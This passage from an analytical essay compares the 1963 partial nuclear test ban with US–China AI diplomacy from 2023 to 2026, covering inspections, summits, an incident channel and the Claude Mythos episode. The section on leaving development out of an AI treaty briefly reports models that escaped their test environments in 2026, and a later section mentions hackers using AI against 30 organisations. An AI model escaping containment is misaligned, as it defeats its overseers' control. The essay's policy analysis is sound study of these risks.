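Seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some ambiguous events. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. The table shows how many visits a year each side would accept on Soviet territory.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
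| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss 100 | "No large number" |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | About 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wants inspections | None |

American officials arrived at 20 inspections by proposing to inspect a fifth of the ambiguous events, which implies about 100 such events a year. If ten of those had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen their sites at random, 20 inspections would have found at least one test about 90 per cent of the time, seven would have found one 53 per cent of the time, and three 27 per cent. With the same ten tests among only 30 ambiguous events, three inspections would have found at least one 72 per cent of the time. The American estimate of Soviet earthquakes was much too high, and the work behind it was so secret that nobody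 found the mistake for several years.

Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister Harold Macmillan, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that three and seven were both arbitrary. Macmillan would have accepted some risk of cheating. He reasoned that a single small test might escape notice, but that weapons designers needed a series, which would attract suspicion.

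A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1962 without an interpreter. The Soviets thought afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. When Khrushchev offered two or three that December, he presented this as accepting an American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that the United States had made no such offer. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams, and which events would justify a visit, so agreeing on a number would not have been enough to complete the treaty.

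### Ten days in Moscow

Leaving out underground tests removed the problem, because each country could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each country also gave up little, because its weapons designers could continue their work underground. The partial ban rates as easy on detection and fairly easy on sacrifice under the four questions used earlier to grade AI issues.

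The West had offered versions of a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time because it wanted a complete ban. On 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy's conciliatory speech, Khrushchev proposed a partial ban. Kennedy still told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew. When nobody answered, the Americans took it as a sign that Moscow did not plan to discuss underground tests.

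The negotiators then turned to a draft that the Americans and British had written in August 1962. By 17 July the Americans had given up an exception for peaceful explosions and the Soviets had accepted a clause allowing a country to withdraw, which settled the main dispute over the text. The Soviet foreign minister stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and the delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July.

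The speed is misleading if the treaty is taken as a model for easy-first diplomacy, because the governments had attempted the hard agreement first. They then used the draft and knowledge from those talks for the easy one. In *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), the Swedish disarmament minister Alva Myrdal suggested that the superpowers chose a test ban after the Cuban crisis because it was the measure they had come closest to preparing.

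### The case for substitution

Critics usually begin with the number of tests. The table uses yearly figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* and leaves out 1963, when the United States conducted 47 tests and the Soviet Union none.

| Tests | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total from the first test to 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Yearly average over that period | 17 | 16 |
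| Yearly average, 1958–1962 | 37 | 34 |
| Yearly average, 1964–1968 | 46 | 15 |
| Total from 1964 to the last test | 683 | 494 |
| Yearly average over that period | 24 | 18 |

Zuckerman overstated the Soviet increase when he wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union both tested far more often after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union's long-run average rose only slightly. In the five years after the treaty, it tested less than half as often as in the five years before, even though the earlier period includes most of the halt in testing. The bombs it tested also became smaller, since nobody could explode anything like its 50-megaton bomb of 1961 underground. American testing increased, but the United States had returned to underground tests two years before the treaty, and nobody knows how many it would have carried out without the treaty.

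The promises Kennedy made at home are better evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, believed continued testing was essential to American superiority, and their opposition could have blocked the treaty in the Senate. Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but treaties need a two-thirds majority, so 15 senators changing sides would have defeated it. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American officials began preparing for larger underground explosions.

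Herbert Scoville, a former CIA and arms control official, saw this as a pattern. In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977), he argued that such promises can do more damage than the agreement does good. He called the 1963 treaty an environmental agreement rather than an arms control one. American designers developed the small warheads for multiple-warhead missiles while testing continued underground, and a complete ban in 1963 would have made that work much harder.

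Kimball and Boese also think the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Western governments had made a similar argument against Soviet proposals for a ban without inspections, saying that unverified promises would give the public an illusion of progress.

Myrdal made the most sweeping version of this criticism in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She accused the superpowers of adopting half-measures that looked like progress but kept the arms race going, and of playing this game against the rest of the world. The political scientist Joseph Kruzel objected in a review that she allowed for no real dilemmas and ignored how much Soviet secrecy limited what was attainable. The inspection dispute supports Kruzel on secrecy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was,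 which gave him a reason to refuse them even if he had no plan to cheat.

In 1967 Myrdal called the 1963 treaty "our greatest disarmament success so far". But she was already complaining that the superpowers were promoting only the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the one measure of the four then on the agenda that required no sacrifice from them. The other three were a complete test ban, an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, and a freeze on missiles and missile defences.

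### The case for a first step

The treaty had a large benefit of its own. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the countries responsible for most of the fallout had stopped. In the earlier comparison of easy and hard agreements, this benefit makes *e* much larger than it would be for a glossary. Someone who valued the partial ban at a tenth of the complete one should have signed the partial ban unless it lowered the chance of a complete ban by more than ten percentage points.

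Supporters also point to later treaties, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The test ban may have helped by improving relations, but US Secretary of State Dean Rusk had begun sounding out allies about non-proliferation in December 1962, before the test ban. Both superpowers also had separate reasons to want the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Soviet Union also feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

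The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped tests at 150 kilotons and looks like the next step after the 1963 ban, but the cap did not take effect until March 1976. According to Scoville, the United States carried out 15 tests above 150 kilotons in the 20 months before that deadline, compared with three in the previous three years. The cap eventually stopped the largest tests, but in the short run it increased their number.

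The Non-Proliferation Treaty did more than the partial ban to bring about a complete test ban. Its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a chance to demand something in return. They got a commitment to finish negotiating a complete ban by 1996. If the partial ban helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, it also contributed indirectly to the complete ban. But that influence took three decades and depended on the deadline for deciding on extension, which the partial ban did not have.

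### Was a complete ban attainable?

The three governments came closest in the spring of 1960, when they had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and temporarily halt those. Their leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt, and were due to meet in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. The partial treaty cannot have caused that failure, because it was signed three years later.

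By July 1963 a complete test ban probably had little chance, so the partial ban is unlikely to have displaced it. Khrushchev had rejected all inspections before the partial treaty was ready, and a complete ban without them would almost certainly have failed in the Senate.

However, the partial ban had been available as a fallback since 1959, which made failing to agree on a complete ban less serious. Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop arguing over three inspections or seven because they had another way to give the public a treaty. American officials saw this risk early. In January 1959 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to offer a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles refused, saying that Washington had to pursue the complete ban even if Moscow had only one chance in a hundred of accepting its terms. Otherwise, he argued, the Soviets could end the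 talks and blame the United States. The same records suggest that a complete ban may have seemed unlikely anyway, so the fallback did not necessarily reduce its chances by much.

The case that the 1963 treaty became a substitute for a complete ban is stronger for the years after 1963. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted, but opposition to a complete ban remained. President Carter reopened talks on one in 1977. Zuckerman, drawing on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Herbert York, says that American and British officials who opposed a ban worked to prevent progress, and that their objections alone would have been enough to stop it. The talks ended after Ronald Reagan became president. In January 1991 other countries tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a complete ban by amending it. The United States refused, which was enough to block the amendment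 because the treaty gives each of its three original members a veto.

A complete ban became attainable when the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By October 2025 it was still not in force because it lacked nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, North Korea is the only country that has announced a test since 1998. The end of testing depended less on a binding treaty than on whether the major powers still wanted to test.

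### How the partial ban got in the way

Of the mechanisms described in the previous section, the record best supports the one in which rivals shift their competition to whatever an agreement leaves out. Kennedy promised more underground testing to get the treaty approved, so the shift was partly deliberate. The laboratories had already opposed a complete ban before 1963, but the promise gave them more money and work to defend.

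The treaty plausibly reduced public pressure, but this effect is harder to measure because the Vietnam War was also drawing activists away. Pressure may have fallen because many people had mainly wanted an end to fallout and got it, rather than because they wrongly believed that the arms race was over. In the early 1970s Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific, while hundreds of American and Soviet underground tests caused much less protest. If fallout was the main concern, telling the public how little the treaty restricted weapons would have done less to keep up the pressure than the nudge experiments suggest.

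Little evidence suggests that the partial ban took officials' time away from a complete ban, since the Geneva disarmament committee kept the complete ban on its agenda. Stalling is a better explanation for the earlier halt in testing than for the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, so it must have been preparing them while the talks continued.

### Leaving development out of an AI treaty

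The AI equivalent of an underground test is training and using advanced models inside a developer's own data centres. Governments could agree to ban the release of dangerous models and to stop their systems from attacking foreign networks, while leaving internal development alone. The 1963 treaty similarly forbids an underground explosion only if radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. Such an agreement would be much easier than a training limit, because outsiders can test a released model and nobody has to admit inspectors. It is also realistic, as MacCarthy and Schonander think US–China talks might eventually cover restrictions on release.

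An AI agreement that covered only released models could prevent serious harm, as the partial test ban did. But developers could keep building more capable systems, and voters would see fewer of the incidents that make them want limits. The agreement would also leave out more of the danger than the 1963 treaty did. The underground tests that the treaty allowed usually kept their debris in the ground, but the models that escaped their test environments in 2026 had not been released.

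Scoville proposed that if governments cannot yet agree to ban an activity, they should at least freeze it at its existing level, as he thought they should have done with underground tests. An AI agreement on release could likewise cap training runs at the size of the largest one so far. This cap would be easier to check than a lower one, because the largest runs need the most chips, although a developer could still hide a run by splitting it among several sites. But the cap would make the agreement harder to reach, because it would restrict the activity that the two governments had left out to make agreement possible.

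## AI agreements from Bletchley Park to Shenzhen, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments announced more than a dozen agreements on advanced AI, mostly at summits. They have not agreed to limit even the release of AI models, let alone their development. The agreements that include both the United States and China are not legally binding and do not restrict what either country may build. These agreements are the only direct evidence on whether easy steps on AI lead to harder ones, though three years is a short time.

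### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, but did not define an unacceptable risk or adopt any rules. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that public bodies should test new models before release. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to do this testing.

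In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety plans with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. This was the closest any of the agreements came to a limit on development, but each company chose its own threshold and no outsider checked it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due before the next summit, but China attended without signing.

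The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and investment, and the new American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the statement did too little to address the harder questions of national security. At New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

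The declarations therefore attracted more signatures as they dealt less with catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of how a framework convention is supposed to develop. The ministers in Seoul had set a deadline, as the ozone negotiators did at Vienna. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the emergence of a likely substitute for CFCs soon helped the ozone negotiations, but the Seoul ministers soon faced a new American government that did not want thresholds.

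The companies' promises had more effect. By the end of 2025, about a dozen developers had published safety plans, and California had made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. This is the clearest case of a binding AI commitment following a voluntary one. However, the binding rule was a state law, not an international agreement, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans before the Seoul summit. The summit probably did more to spread the practice to other companies than to lead to the law.

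### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both resolutions were non-binding. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI once a year. The panel may not prescribe policies or examine military uses. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

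By then Washington opposed a larger UN role. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China still prefers the UN. In September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but said the UN should be the main channel.

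### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the talks focused on military uses, and that the White House sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion turned to political and trade disputes. Asia Society's analysts thought that neither side had brought enough expertise. The governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and never held a second round.

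On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this affirmation, together with a vaguer sentence about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not say what human control requires. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack might technically make the decision, but could do little to check the warning.

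The Geneva talks may have helped to produce the Lima statement. The same American administration was in office for both, and both concerned military AI. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. China agreed six months later in the Lima statement, though the pledge had little depth.

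Later that month the United States and its partners launched the network of AI safety institutes, which left out China. The institutes have grown more than any other result of Bletchley. They began as two national offices and now run joint tests of models, but only among governments that already trusted each other fairly well.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

AI came up only briefly when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models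 away from non-state actors, such as criminal groups. China confirmed only that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue.

Neither government wants criminals to have powerful models, but keeping the models from them is a hard issue because almost all of China's are open source, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to change this as an attempt to make its companies less competitive. The agreement that the two governments announced in September was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and it does not include Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals.

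The first round of the dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed on the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

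Berkowitz pointed out that the governments had not made clear which incidents the channel was for or what each side would have to tell the other. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic revealed that hackers linked to China had used AI to attack 30 organisations with little human direction. Washington would have no reason to use the channel in such a case if it is only for accidents, but if it covers any serious event involving AI, Washington could demand an explanation, and Beijing would have to admit responsibility, deny it or say nothing. The American government could face the same choice, since Trump told reporters after the May summit, as quoted by CSIS, that "what they do, we do too".

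### Three weeks in November

Bessent described the dialogue's aims to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings and share ways of keeping AI subject to human judgement. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was more specific than the September wording, but it described only what one government expected. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

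Less than a week later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing because buyers might divert the chips. The news broke on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia.

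According to the official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's own department was therefore preparing to exchange testing methods with China while tightening limits on China's access to chips, so the timing did not result from one department failing to tell another.

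Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The next day Bessent reported the understanding that humans should be involved in major military action and, according to AsiaOne, counted it among the trip's major achievements.

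The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails or an agreement on military AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

The governments had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions it, and there seem to have been no public reports of it by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as enough. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up to negotiate tariff cuts, did meet on 13 November.

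It is also unclear whether the incident channel works. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government appears to have announced who answers it or reported any test of it.

Trump and Xi could deal with both matters at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Local experts told Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, that AI might be a major topic. However, the two governments do not seem to have announced any AI agreement for the summit, and Reuters expects the leaders to discuss the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*,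 that the United States had stripped down the official agenda. Any progress on AI will therefore probably depend on the leaders' private meeting.

### Coordination or collaboration?

The table classifies the agreements by whether a party would gain by breaking them. The Lima pledge counts as coordination because neither government would gain by letting a machine make a nuclear decision.

| Date | Agreement | What the parties left open | Kind of problem |
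|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley: identify shared risks | Which risks are unacceptable | Coordination |
| May 2024 | Seoul: companies stop at their own thresholds | The thresholds, and who checks | Collaboration |
| May 2024 | Seoul: ministers propose shared thresholds | The thresholds | Coordination to define them, collaboration to keep them |
| Nov 2024 | Lima: human control of nuclear weapons | What control requires | Coordination |
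| Nov 2024 | Institutes' network: share testing methods | How governments use the results | Coordination |
| Feb 2025, Feb 2026 | Paris and New Delhi: general principles | Almost everything | Coordination |
| Aug 2025 | UN panel and dialogue | What governments do with the findings | Coordination |
| May 2026 | Beijing: keep models from non-state actors (American account) | What happens to open-source models | Collaboration |
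| Sept 2026 | Washington: dialogue | Subjects and participants | Coordination |
| Sept 2026 | Washington: incident channel | Which incidents, and what to report | Coordination to open it, collaboration to use it honestly |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen: "minimum guardrails" | What they are | Impossible to say |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen: humans involved in major military action (American account) | "Major" and "involved" | Depends on the meaning |

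Where an agreement addresses a collaboration problem, the parties left out what would have made it enforceable, such as a threshold or an inspector. Premise 1 of the easy-first argument therefore holds for coordination problems. The record contains no evidence that the United States and China can yet agree on even a small enforceable restriction on AI.

### From nuclear weapons to major military action

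The Lima pledge is the best candidate for an easy agreement that led to a deeper one. If Bessent is right, the two governments extended its principle of human control two years later from nuclear launches to all major military action, where the promise may be much harder to keep.

The depth of the new understanding depends on whether it covers decisions during a battle, and neither government has said that it does. In his clearest statement of it, Bessent said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. A blockade or an invasion would easily meet this condition, because leaders already make such decisions themselves and would not want software to make them. If the understanding covers only the decision to launch an operation, it is nearly as easy as the Lima pledge.

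The agreement took a weaker form as its scope grew. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments published the same commitment. In 2026 the American treasury secretary described a commitment in a television interview, but the Chinese account contained only Xi's general remark about human control. The scope also grew less than it seems, because the Lima statement already included the sentence about prudence in all military uses of AI.

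A separate series of conferences on military AI suggests that the United States and China were not moving steadily towards restraint. Both were among the more than 60 countries that supported the first conference's statement in The Hague in 2023. China did not support the more detailed plan that followed in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a text affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, and neither the United States nor China did. Nine months later their leaders reached their understanding in Shenzhen. They may have changed their minds, but they may also have preferred a spoken understanding to a detailed text.

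No public evidence shows that anyone in Shenzhen relied on the Lima pledge. It could still have helped, especially on the Chinese side, where Xi had approved the earlier wording himself. Suppose the pledge was equally likely to have helped or done nothing, and that the Shenzhen understanding had a 40 per cent chance with the pledge's help and a 30 per cent chance without it. The understanding then raises the probability that the pledge helped from 50 to only 57 per cent. A text that repeated the nuclear sentence and extended it to named kinds of weapon would be much stronger evidence that the pledge helped.

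In two other cases, governments moved from a more demanding aim to a less demanding one. In Seoul, ministers promised shared thresholds, but they never produced them. Between May and September 2026, the American aim of keeping models away from criminals gave way to an exchange of views.

### How much did Claude Mythos matter?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the movement to restart US–China talks on AI. The timing supports their view, since official talks had lapsed for almost two years and the leaders agreed on a dialogue about five weeks after the announcement.

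When Trump and Xi met a few months earlier in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi mentioned AI as a possible field for cooperation, but they settled on a trade truce and did not set up an AI dialogue. Bessent's stated aim in May 2026 was to keep dangerous models from non-state actors. That also fits the alarm over Mythos better than it fits earlier diplomacy, since the Geneva talks had been about military uses.

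Mythos only partly explains the dialogue. The governments had planned Trump's visit to Beijing before Anthropic's announcement, and the truce had left more room for other subjects. The alarm probably put AI on the agenda, but the leaders still spent little time on it.

Earlier talks may have influenced what the governments agreed on once they were alarmed. Researchers had been proposing an incident hotline since at least 2024, and the idea of human control over military decisions came from the Lima talks rather than from the alarm over Mythos. The 1963 hotline and test ban also drew on ideas that predated the Cuban missile crisis. On this evidence, early work on AI can affect what leaders sign after a scare, but it did not lead them to negotiate.

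The same alarm also made some cooperation harder, leaving America and China least willing to jointly test the models that most need testing. Anthropic invited other organisations to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, and the project grew to 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions on the safer version but still limits the latest Mythos model to approved American users.

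A frightening event was enough to restart talks between the US and China in 2026, but not to make either government accept a restriction on its own developers. By September, AI company leaders were calling for slower development, but Trump and Xi both rebuffed them, as Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported.

### Spillover, trust, capacity and crowding out

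The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, where the officials were already meeting. Tariff cuts work just as well without an AI dialogue, so the trade talks made it convenient to discuss AI but did not create the pressure to do so that spillover would involve. If the trade truce ends in January, the AI talks could lose their venue.

The incident channel is a better place to look for spillover. Work on a shared severity scale would be the first clear sign that one AI agreement was leading to another, but neither government seems to have announced any such work. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on contacts between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Spillover would need such contacts, so the apparent lack of a November round is discouraging.

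There is little sign in American officials' statements that the two governments have become less worried about each other's progress, as growing trust should have made them. In early September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By the standard of costly signals, the chip rule gave Beijing more information about American intentions than the dialogue did.

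China's response to the chip rule supports the trust explanation. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, but in November 2026 Xi met Trump three days after news of the rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Xi also had another reason to be cordial, because he was hosting a large regional summit and wanted it to go well. If there is trust, it seems to be between the two men. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, an assurance that does not cover their successors.

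George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, suggested that the two sides start with farm trade because it is relatively easy and could build mutual trust. China's soybean purchases may well make the next meeting friendlier, but they are little evidence that China would keep to a limit on AI training, because it could easily buy soybeans without intending to comply.

Early agreements have built some capacity, but almost none that the United States and China share. The safety institutes have learned to test models together, but China has not taken part. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be the two governments' first joint work of this kind, if it takes place. The chip rule will give American officials better information about who uses advanced chips abroad. A future treaty would need similar information, but China could hardly rely on American records.

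The order of events matters most in judging whether the incident channel crowded out limits on AI. Trump and Xi had rebuffed calls to slow development before they announced the channel, and Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This suggests that the leaders' opposition, rather than the channel, prevented limits. China did not treat the dialogue as a substitute for wider rules either, since its spokesman pointed to the UN when asked about global governance.

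There are still reasons to watch for crowding out. The September agreement followed weeks of growing public demands for stricter regulation, which is when an easy agreement is most likely to relieve the pressure on leaders. The United States has also been willing to hold back to protect a negotiation. According to CSIS, it paused plans in December 2025 to sanction China for hacking American telephone networks because officials feared this would damage the trade deal. It has not held back on chips to protect the AI dialogue. If it did, or if officials began to cite "minimum guardrails" as a reason to refuse stronger ones, there would be much better evidence of crowding out.

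## Hard issues first, parallel tracks and the time available

Three years of easy agreements on AI have not produced a binding limit. Earlier sequences often took longer, but premise 5 requires the sequence to finish before developers build the systems that limits would forbid, and AI is improving much faster than missiles did.

### How long earlier sequences took

The table shows the time from an early, easy agreement to the first binding limit on the same subject, measured by date of signature or adoption.

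| Easy step | Binding limit | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | INF treaty, 1987 | 1.2 |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5.6 |
| Air-pollution convention, 1979 | First sulphur protocol, 1985 | 5.7 |
| Hotline, 1963 | SALT I, 1972 | 8.9 |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, 2012 | 9.5 |
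| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | CFE treaty, 1990 | 15 |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Complete test ban, 1996 | 20 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Complete test ban, 1996 | 33 |
| India–Pakistan pledge on nuclear sites, 1988 | None | 38 so far |
| Data exchanges on biology, 1986 | No verification of the existing ban | 40 so far |

The nine sequences that reached a limit took a median of about nine years. Including the other two raises the median only to nine and a half. The typical wait is probably longer, because scholars study successful treaties more than failed ones. The shortest wait in the table would also be twelve years if counted from Helsinki instead of Stockholm. In several sequences, the easy step did little to bring about the limit.

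A nine-year period starting at the Bletchley summit would end in late 2032, and one starting at the Washington summit would end in 2035. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites independent experts whose median estimates of when AI will automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. According to the draft, AI could then become far more capable than people within months or a few years.

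Waiting also makes a limit harder to enforce. According to the draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, too few to fall under the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of chips about 240 times smaller than today. The trend could also speed up or slow down. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, equaled almost two years of ordinary progress.

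### When a shock shortens the wait

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden picked up the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires states to give early warning of accidents whose fallout could cross a border, and the other concerns emergency help. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the warning convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties.

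Both conventions were easy to agree on because neither restricts how a country builds or runs a reactor, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets each state decide for itself whether it can help. The IAEA's expert group could also build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Even so, it had to record several rival proposals about which accidents the duty to warn should cover. A binding convention on reactor safety did not follow until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties.

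The record of the special session suggests that governments moved quickly to reassure the public so that the nuclear industry could continue. One delegate told the IAEA that the industry's future was at stake, along with some developing countries' access to cheap energy. After an AI accident, companies and governments might support a reporting treaty for the same reason, and that treaty could then take the place of limits on AI when limits were most attainable.

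Other shocks had mixed results. The partial test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators had already spent almost five years on the subject. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, and governments had already scheduled those talks. Covid-19 helped much less. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the disease appeared, and left the dispute over sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. As with Chernobyl, the alarm over Claude Mythos was followed within six months by a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit. A shock seems to speed up agreements that are easy or already partly drafted. Governments that want a limit after the next shock would have to draft it beforehand.

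### A calculation on waiting

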